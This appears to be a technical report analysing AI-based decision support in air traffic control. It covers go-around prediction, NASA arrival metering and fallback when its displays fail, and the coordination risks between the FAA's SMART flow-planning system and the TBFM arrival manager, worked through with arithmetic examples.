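The European project SafeOPS studied how controllers act on a machine-learned prediction that may be wrong, in this case a warning that an arriving aircraft will go around. In *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*, Beller, Özer and colleagues worked with five controllers on a simple simulation of one runway at Munich, with a departure waiting to use the gap in front of an arrival.

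Without a warning, the arrival went around just after the departure took off, and the two came within 1.93 miles of each other at almost the same height. With a correct warning when the arrival was 4 miles out, the controllers kept the departure on the runway, sent the arrival around and then released the departure. The aircraft stayed vertically separated throughout. A correct warning at 6 miles also helped, but one at 2 miles came too late to change anything.

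A false warning at 4 miles looks identical to a true one. The departure had already lined up, so the controllers again kept it there and sent around an arrival that would have landed normally. The aircraft stayed safely separated, but the airport lost a landing and the controllers had an extra go-around to handle.

If a false warning leads to a go-around, anyone who later checks the predictor against the records would count that warning as correct. At 4 miles, the predictor caught 21% of go-arounds, and 87% of its warnings were right. Applied to the project's data of 646 go-arounds in about 227,000 approaches, those rates give 135 true warnings and 20 false ones. If controllers responded to all 20 false warnings as they did in the simulation, every warning would appear correct.

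Those rates also leave 511 go-arounds without a warning. An approach with no warning would still have a 2.25 in 1,000 chance of a go-around, only slightly below the 2.85 in 1,000 for all approaches. Beller, Humm and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, therefore warn against treating the absence of a go-around prediction as a prediction of a landing, or making take-off clearances depend on it. Their risk analysis lists such overconfidence as a possible but highly unlikely drawback. The false beliefs about speed advisories suggest that it may be more likely than that.

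The simulation shows which tactics controllers chose when they took the warnings seriously. It does not measure how often they would do so at work, because the researchers scripted the warnings and assumed controllers would be willing to use them. The simulation also left out missed warnings and human factors.

### When the tool disappears

Losing the schedule in the middle of a busy period is worse than never having had it, because aircraft are already spaced closely to fit it. In one set of NASA simulations, the tools reduced the spacing error at the start of final approach from 31 seconds to 24 (the margin that covers 95% of aircraft pairs). Robinson and colleagues point out that a smaller error lets the schedule put aircraft closer together.

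If the smallest safe gap is 68 seconds and the schedule adds 24, the scheduled gap is 92 seconds. With the tools working, 2.5% of gaps would be too short unless a controller corrected them. If the tools fail and the error returns to 31 seconds, that share rises to about 6.5%, assuming normally distributed errors. At 39 landings an hour, short gaps would rise from one an hour to between two and three, and controllers would have to find them without the circles.

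Widening each gap by 7 seconds delays the fifteenth aircraft in the stream by 98 seconds, which is more than speed changes in the terminal area can absorb on any route. The scheduled times freeze before the descent, 20 to 30 minutes before landing, so between 13 and 20 aircraft are already committed when the failure occurs. En-route controllers can slow the traffic behind these aircraft, but approach controllers will have to vector many of the committed ones.

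The closest evidence on working without the displays is the NASA condition in which controllers had metered traffic but no circles. They vectored 32% of flights off their routes, compared with 8% when they had the circles. They knew from the start that they would have to vector more, so a sudden failure would probably be harder. The scheduling software also kept running, so the traffic continued to arrive in good order.

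Most of the simulations used retired controllers with 20 to 30 years' experience, who had learned to merge traffic by eye. The results also cannot show how well controllers would merge traffic without the circles if they had always used them, or had not worked without them for a year.

A fallback would need at least these parts:

- **The circles must disappear as soon as the schedule stops updating.** A circle that keeps moving along an old plan looks valid, and following it would be an unsafe control action of the "applied too long" kind.
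- **Controllers need the last agreed order** as a plain list that shows the time of its last update and includes any suspended flights.
- **En-route and approach units must agree a lower landing rate in advance**, so that nobody has to negotiate it during the failure.
- **Some help with spacing should not depend on the schedule.** Bienert, Borade and colleagues tested NASA's displays together with the FAA's proximity alerts, which draw warning cones on the radar screen. If the alerts run on separate data, they could keep working when the schedule fails.

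Simulation organisers could test the fallback by switching off the displays without notice at the busiest moment and measuring how long controllers take to restore safe gaps. The test should include controllers who trained with the tool from the beginning.

### How good the evidence is for each remedy

There is some evidence that controllers find explanations convenient, but hardly any that explanations protect against errors. The controllers at Alicante found ISA's explanations clear, but nobody tested whether the explanations helped them catch a wrong sequence. The controllers at Phoenix mostly asked what the sequence was and seldom asked why. A display that shows every flight in the stream, including suspended and crossing flights, would have answered most of their questions.

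The evidence on confidence displays is mostly negative. Tielrooij's three experiments found no advantage in showing uncertainty on the time line. Some of the controllers who advised SafeOPS said they would be happy with a fast, reliable signal that a go-around had begun, which involves no probability. The equivalent for metering would be a signal that an aircraft has left its slot or that its frozen time has changed, like the brief highlight the Rome controller wanted.

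Regular practice without the tool is sensible, and the NASA results show that experienced controllers can handle metered traffic without the displays. How often they need to practise to keep this skill is unknown. The SafeOPS guidelines recommend training against over-reliance, but this recommendation is not based on a test. MITRE, an American research organisation, simulated metering together with airborne spacing and concluded that the tools needed to support trust require further study.

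Logging the reasons for overrides has the least direct evidence behind it, but it would fill a gap. The Italian arrival manager detects what controllers do by recalculating each flight as it moves. It can detect that an aircraft has not absorbed its two-minute delay, but not whether the controller disagreed, was too busy or found the delay impossible to apply. Letting controllers choose from three or four reasons would distinguish these cases, provided they could do so after the busy period.

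Researchers cannot tell from a complete log of overrides alone whether controllers trust the tool to the right degree. Suppose two teams each receive 1,000 changes, of which 50 are wrong. The first team overrides 40 wrong changes and 10 good ones, while the second overrides 5 wrong changes and 45 good ones. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the first team lets 10 errors through and the second lets 45 through.

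A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret. In the earlier arithmetic, overrides of wrong advice drop from 40 per 1,000 changes to 6 with the better tool. If controllers had stayed as alert as before, there would have been 16, so most of the drop comes from better advice and the rest from weaker checking. To separate the two, reviewers would have to examine a sample of the changes that controllers followed, because those changes include all the uncaught errors.

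## Flow management and the arrival schedule in the United States

An approach controller can delay an aircraft by a minute or two, but does not control how many aircraft are coming. Flow managers largely determine that number hours earlier, when they set departure times and routes. In the United States, they are now helped by SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), an AI planning system that the FAA put into use in September 2026. SMART works one layer above Time-Based Flow Management (TBFM), the FAA's arrival manager. Even if each layer works correctly, the runway can still get too many or too few aircraft, because both layers act on the same delays.

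### What SMART does and who decides

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced a contract in June with the startup Air Space Intelligence, which supplies two connected products. Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) replaces the decades-old software that the FAA's national Command Center uses to match demand to capacity. SMART, an enhancement within FMDS, coordinates schedules and routes before aircraft depart.

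The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a cloud-based platform that predicts traffic from airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints. The FAA and the airlines can then use the same forecast to agree on routes and departure times. The fact sheet describes SMART as a "planning layer", with controllers still responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

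The first deployment of SMART was meant to be small. Daleo reports a plan to start with en-route airspace at 24,000 feet and above in *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. The Centre for Aviation's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026) quotes an FAA adviser calling this a "bounded introduction" and reports that key functions still had to be defined in June. SMART went live around Washington's three main airports on September 21, and the FAA extended it to all 22 en-route centers on November 10.

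Specialists in Washington study the output and forward recommendations to the Command Center in Virginia, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. The Center sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Hurt (2026) reports in *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* that airlines can then turn down a reroute.

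These approvals are separate checks only if each person knows something that the previous one did not. A facility manager knows which sectors are short of staff, and an airline knows how much fuel the flight has. If they approve a reroute just because the Command Center already has, the four approvals amount to only one check. The approvals also take time. If they take 20 minutes, a storm moving at 30 knots will have travelled 10 nautical miles since the software calculated the route around it.

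It is also not quite clear who makes the final decision at a facility. Ryan says local management decides, while Hurt says local controllers can choose to accept a recommendation. The difference matters when a manager has accepted a reroute and the controller handling the flight thinks it is a bad idea. An STPA would have to settle this before going further, because the control structure needs to show who can stop a recommendation.

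### Results and criticism

Ryan reports that the FAA had counted 180 flights rerouted with SMART's help by November 10, each saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel. Together they saved a total of 30 hours of flying time over 50 days, at fewer than four flights a day. Use seems to be concentrated on days with bad weather. Delta told Hurt that on November 4 alone, 29 of its flights in Atlanta accepted reroutes, and Atlanta-area facilities accepted 50 of 58 recommendations.

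An acceptance rate of 86% could mean that the advice was good or that people didn't check it carefully. Somebody would have to examine the accepted recommendations to find out which, as with the controllers' overrides in terminal metering.

The 10-minute average probably also overstates the benefit at a busy airport. Suppose a reroute brings a flight to a full arrival queue 10 minutes earlier, and the runway takes one aircraft every two minutes. The flight moves up five places and lands 10 minutes sooner. But each of the five flights it overtakes lands two minutes later, so the total saving in landing times is zero. The saving is real if the runway has free slots, but the published average doesn't distinguish the two cases.

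These figures all measure efficiency, but the critics are mostly asking about safety. In a letter of October 9, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers asked whether the FAA had completed a formal safety risk assessment, and how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They also asked whether controllers can override a recommendation that their facility's leadership has accepted, and whether anyone records these overrides. The lawmakers had heard that some frontline staff learned of the launch only days ahead, or not at all.

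The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment, but the national expansion came on day 50. Ryan reports that the FAA did not answer their questions about testing and training when it announced the expansion.

Other House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office for an audit on October 13. They worried that SMART could interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information" (Ortutay and Funk, 2026, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*). The seriousness of the second concern, unlike the first, depends on what kind of model SMART uses, a question also raised in the October 9 letter. Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, told the same reporters that there has to be a way to verify the system's output before it reaches controllers.

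Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped flights nationwide. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor, noting that it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The lack of a direct feed is a good reason to think SMART did not take down the network, but it is less reassuring about SMART's recommendations, because those reach air traffic control through people. On November 24, a group of 24 House Democrats asked for proof of validation and for the safeguards against a SMART outage, with an answer due by November 30.

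### How SMART connects to TBFM

Neither the fact sheet nor the contract announcement mentions TBFM. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control System Command Center (ATCSCC)* comes closest to describing a link, as it lists airborne metering among the measures the Command Center can use, along with reroutes, ground stops and ground delay programmes. The Command Center can therefore coordinate the two layers by having people talk to each other, but these documents do not state whether any data pass between the layers automatically.

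If SMART sends nothing directly into air traffic control, TBFM presumably does not receive SMART's recommendations. Their effects would still reach TBFM, because a reroute changes the flight plan and a late departure changes the take-off time. SMART may or may not receive the delays that TBFM assigns. Without them, it would have to infer from aircraft positions why a flight is running late.

The original limit of 24,000 feet would not separate the layers either, because an aircraft's cruise route determines when it reaches its descent and often from which direction. A reroute during cruise can therefore move a flight to a different arrival stream, and TBFM then has to fit it into that stream's schedule.

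| | Flow management | Arrival management |
|---|---|---|
| FAA software | FMDS, including SMART | TBFM |
| What people use it to change | Departure times, routes, arrivals per hour | Landing order and scheduled times |
| Where most of the delay happens | At the gate | In the air |
| When a correction takes effect at the runway | After the flight has departed and flown there, often hours later | Within minutes |

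The two layers partly overlap because TBFM also affects some departures. Towers near the destination may have to get a release time that fits the arrival schedule, so either layer can delay a short flight on the ground.

### Thirty-six arrivals for thirty slots

Suppose flow managers release enough flights for 36 arrivals an hour, but the runway can take only 30. That rate of 36 may have been right when they planned it. A strong headwind, for example, can cut the landing rate by about six arrivals an hour, and forecasters can easily fail to predict one several hours ahead.

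Six more aircraft arrive each hour than land, so after two hours 12 are waiting. The last of them needs 12 slots of two minutes each, which is a delay of 24 minutes. More generally, aircraft number n arrives after 5n/3 minutes and lands after 2n minutes, so it waits

2n − 5n/3 = n/3 minutes

The 72 aircraft in the two hours wait more than 14 hours between them.

TBFM can put these aircraft in a good order and give each a correct time, but it cannot create more slots. Slowing aircraft down absorbs only a few of the 24 minutes of delay, even with an extended planning horizon. Controllers must absorb the rest with holding patterns or long detours. Twelve aircraft stacked 1,000 feet apart in one pattern would span 11,000 feet, so controllers would need several patterns and have to watch all of them. The plan therefore leads to H-3, more traffic than a sector's controllers can safely handle.

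It leads rather suddenly to H-4, the threat to fuel reserves. Suppose every flight has fuel for 20 minutes of delay before it has to divert. By the formula, the first 60 aircraft, which arrive over an hour and 40 minutes, are all within that limit, and the 12 that arrive in the last 20 minutes all exceed it. In reality some flights carry more fuel than others, so the trouble would start earlier and build more gradually, but it would still not be visible in an average delay of 12 minutes.

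Flow managers can react as soon as they see the queue, but the effect is delayed. Suppose they cut the rate to 30 an hour after one hour, when six aircraft are waiting, and all the flights take two hours. Aircraft that have already taken off keep arriving at 36 an hour for another two hours. By then 18 aircraft are waiting, and the last faces a 36-minute wait. A rate of 30 an hour only stops the queue from growing, so to clear it the flow managers would have to cut the rate to 24 an hour for three hours.

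Holding short flights on the ground takes effect sooner than holding long ones, so short flights tend to get more than their share of the delay.

The unsafe control action here is that flow managers kept a release rate in force after the runway's capacity had fallen below it. This happened even though the forecast was reasonable, TBFM scheduled correctly, and the flow managers corrected the rate when they saw the queue.

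### The same delay removed twice

Now suppose both layers respond to the same problem. The forecast for the hour from 17:00 is 36 arrivals on a runway that can take 30 an hour, so the last flight would wait 12 minutes. Only 24 arrivals are planned for the next hour, so moving six flights into it would bring both hours to the runway's capacity.

The flow managers hold six flights at distant airports. Meanwhile the arrival side, whose information does not yet include those holds, gives later release times to six other flights at nearby airports. Each group has removed the 12-minute delay it saw.

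| | Planned | Six flights moved | Twelve flights moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals from 17:00 to 18:00 | 36 | 30 | 24 |
| Slots left empty in that hour | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Arrivals from 18:00 to 19:00 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
| Longest delay in the second hour | 12 min at the start, then falling | None | 12 min |

With twelve flights moved, the runway is idle for 12 minutes while passengers bound for it wait at their departure gates. This is wasteful but not dangerous. The problem comes an hour later, when 36 aircraft arrive for 30 slots and the 12-minute delay returns. If both layers detect the delay and each removes it again, they can push the same peak through the whole evening. Each time, more of the flights have already been delayed once, and the controllers have less of their shift left to recover.

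The record of that first hour, which shows 24 landings, can also distort the next forecast. Suppose the forecasting software treats landings as a measure of capacity and averages the 24 with its earlier figure of 30. It estimates 27, flow managers release 27 flights, and 27 land. The forecast appears accurate, although the runway could have taken three more. The same problem arises when a landing-time predictor is trained on landings it influenced, but here the missing aircraft never appear in the arrival data.

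This problem is fairly easy to fix. The number of landings measures a runway's capacity only while aircraft are waiting to use it, so the software should estimate capacity from periods with a queue and leave out the hour with the six empty slots.

### Forecasts that disagree, and forecasts that agree wrongly

SMART and TBFM may predict different arrival times for the same flight. Some disagreement is normal because they process the flight at different stages. Suppose SMART predicts that a flight from Denver will arrive at 17:02, and TBFM predicts 17:10. Flow managers working from SMART's prediction think the 17:10 slot is free and release a short flight to fill it. TBFM then has two aircraft for one slot, so it delays one of them and every aircraft behind it up to the next gap.

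One such flight wastes a couple of minutes. But predictions for aircraft still on the ground are poor, and Tielrooij puts their standard deviation at 15 minutes. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about half of these flights will miss their planned time by more than 10 minutes, or five slots. A flow manager therefore cannot guarantee exact slots to flights at the gate.

Scatter of this size matters even when the total is right. If flow managers plan exactly 30 evenly spaced arrivals an hour, and each flight's actual time varies independently with that standard deviation, about one in five 15-minute periods will bring ten or more aircraft. The runway can land only seven or eight in that time. Better flow management cannot replace arrival metering, because these bunches would still need to be managed.

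Giving both layers the same data is one remedy for disagreement, and much of SMART's appeal. In its fact sheet, the FAA promises a single shared picture of schedules, weather and capacity. But an error in shared data can make both layers wrong at once. Suppose both use a forecast that a storm will clear the airport at 17:00, and plan for 36 arrivals an hour from then on, but the storm stays until 18:00. Anyone who compared the two plans beforehand would have seen that they agreed, and might have trusted them more as a result.

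Suppose, using invented rates, that each layer's plan is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong together only 1% of the time. But if a bad shared weather forecast causes most of the errors and occurs 8% of the time, both are wrong together slightly more than 8% of the time, and checking one against the other hardly helps. Sharing the data still seems better on balance, because two plans built on different weather data cause trouble every day. The independent check should come from outside both tools, such as a count of aircraft that landed in the last 15 minutes.

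Ortutay and Funk report that the FAA currently closes large rectangular blocks of airspace around storms, and that SMART is supposed to find gaps that aircraft could safely use. An FAA official told Hurt that flights can now go where the older system would have kept them out. The large closures were inefficient, but some of the unused airspace served as a safety margin. If SMART sends 15 flights through a gap 30 miles wide and the gap closes, 15 crews will need a new route at about the same time, probably from the same controller. A plan for using a gap therefore needs a second route with enough room for the flights already committed to the first.

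### A second delay for the same flight

A flight can also lose time to each layer in turn. For example, a ground delay programme might hold a one-hour flight to a busy airport for 40 minutes. When the flight is ready to leave, the tower asks for a release time, and the arrival schedule has no opening for another 15 minutes. In the air, a controller slows the flight, which adds four minutes. The flight has lost 59 minutes in total, although each delay made sense to the person who assigned it.

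Flights already in the air come first. Suppose 24 long flights and 12 short ones compete for the same 30 slots. If the long flights all leave on time, they take 24 slots and leave six for the 12 short flights. Spreading the shortage in proportion would give the long flights 20 slots and the short ones 10, but someone has to do that before the long flights take off, and the arrival manager doesn't deal with them until after that.

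NASA addressed this problem in its research on Integrated Demand Management, in which the flow programme is meant to shape traffic before it reaches TBFM, so that TBFM has only small corrections left to make. NASA developed the concept in simulations of arrivals at Newark, using the FAA's flow and metering tools of the time. This division of labour is sensible and fits the arithmetic above. However, the simulations do not show how SMART and TBFM work together, because their flow software was different and was used by different people.

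European work on balancing demand has approached the problem from the arrival end. The Network Manager can issue a target time of arrival with a departure slot, so that everyone knows what arrival time the ground delay was meant to achieve and the crew knows not to hurry. Without a target time, a crew that leaves 12 minutes late on a two-hour flight may well fly 5% faster to make up time, which recovers nearly six minutes. The flight then arrives earlier than planned, and a controller has to slow it down.

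Departure times still vary when flights have target times. The standard European departure window runs from 5 minutes before the assigned take-off time to 10 minutes after it. That is narrower than the 20 minutes Tielrooij gives, but it still covers seven or eight landing slots at 30 an hour. The extended arrival managers described earlier can correct two or three minutes of that variation by changing speed alone. A flow programme can therefore get the right number of aircraft into the right half-hour, and it is reasonable to leave their order to the arrival manager.

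Double delay mainly affects cost and fairness. It becomes a safety problem if a flight burns fuel while waiting with its engines running and is then delayed a third time in the air because the arrival schedule does not distinguish it from other flights.

### A runway change that reaches one layer first

At 16:00 the wind shifts and the airport changes runways, which reduces the landing rate from 36 to 30 an hour. The effects depend on who learns of the change late.

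If TBFM has the new rate at once but the flow managers learn of it at 16:30, they release flights at the old rate for half an hour. This adds three aircraft and six minutes of delay, on top of the delay that flights already in the air will cause. The arrival schedule is still correct, however, and controllers can see the delay on it.

The opposite case, in which the flow managers have reduced the rate but TBFM still uses the old one, is worse. Suppose TBFM keeps scheduling aircraft 100 seconds apart when the new conditions require 120. Controllers who follow the schedule will deliver them too close together, which could lead to H-1, a loss of separation, or H-2, a landing on an occupied runway. The flow managers' correction does not affect aircraft already on their way. It may also be falsely reassuring, because the Command Center will tell anyone who calls that it has dealt with the runway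 change.

The layer closest to the runway should therefore get the lower rate first. When the rate goes up, TBFM can wait until everyone has the new rate, because the worst result is a few unused slots.

### Who corrects a delay, how fast, and with what information

The first constraint is that only one party must be responsible for each part of a delay. A practical rule would divide delay by size and by whether the flight has taken off. Flow managers would assign the large delays to flights still at the gate, leaving the arrival manager a small amount that controllers can absorb in the air. For a 12-minute delay, flow managers might assign eight minutes at the gate and leave four. When nearby departures need new release times, flow managers and the arrival manager would have to agree on who assigns them, because both have authority over those flights.

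Flow managers leave the four minutes deliberately. If they try to remove all of it, any late flight leaves its runway slot empty because no other aircraft is waiting to use it. Two aircraft in the queue are enough to cover most small gaps and use little fuel. An airport with little holding space or difficult diversions might accept some empty slots to keep the queue shorter.

The second constraint concerns speed. **Flow managers must not correct a delay again until they have counted the corrections already on their way.** Let E be the number of excess flights in the forecast, and U the number of flights already held whose new times have not yet reached the forecast. The correction still needed is

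E − U

Suppose the forecast shows six too many flights and the managers hold six. Ten minutes later the forecast still shows six too many because it does not yet include the new departure times. Without U, the managers would hold another six, and by the third update they would have held 18 flights when only six needed holding. The FAA says SMART updates its recommendations continuously. Continuous updates make this mistake easier because they give managers more chances to react to an outdated forecast.

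Counting U is better than imposing a waiting period, but a waiting period is easier to enforce. An airport could let the arrival manager react within minutes but allow the flow rate to change only every 30 minutes. A closed runway or an emergency would have to be exempt, because waiting would then be more dangerous than changing the rate.

The third constraint is about feedback. Most of the scenarios above need only a few pieces of information to reach the other layer:

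| Information | Who needs it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flights held or rerouted, with their new times | Arrival manager | Both layers remove the same delay |
| Aircraft waiting, and the longest delay still to come | Flow managers | They keep releasing 36 flights an hour for 30 slots |
| Delay each flight has already had, and why | Both | The same flight keeps losing time |
| Crews' reports of how long they can wait | Sequence manager and flow managers | The average delay looks acceptable until several crews run short together |
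| Runway and landing rate, with the time they take effect | Both, TBFM first if the rate falls | Aircraft arrive too close together |
| Empty slots, and whether anyone was waiting | Whoever trains the forecast | Low demand looks like low capacity |

This list should also include recommendations that people refuse. If a facility turns down a reroute because a sector is short of staff, SMART needs to receive that reason, or it will probably propose the same route for the next flight. The lawmakers' question about how the FAA records overrides is therefore technical as well as political.

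Losing SMART should be less urgent than losing the arrival schedule, because TBFM and the controllers can continue to manage the flights already in the air. An outage still needs its own plan, which must make old recommendations expire and give the Command Center a landing rate it can use without SMART. Restarting traffic after a stop may be harder. If a stop holds back 30 flights to an airport that can land 30 an hour, and they all leave at once on top of the next hour's 30 flights, the last arrival will wait an hour.

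The FAA could test most of this without affecting live traffic by running both layers together on recorded days of traffic. Testers would delay notice of a runway change to one layer, give both layers a storm forecast that is wrong by an hour, and withhold some of the messages between them. They should measure the longest airborne delay as well as the average. They should also count the slots that go unused while a flight that could have used one waits on the ground, since this is the clearest sign that two people have corrected for the same problem.
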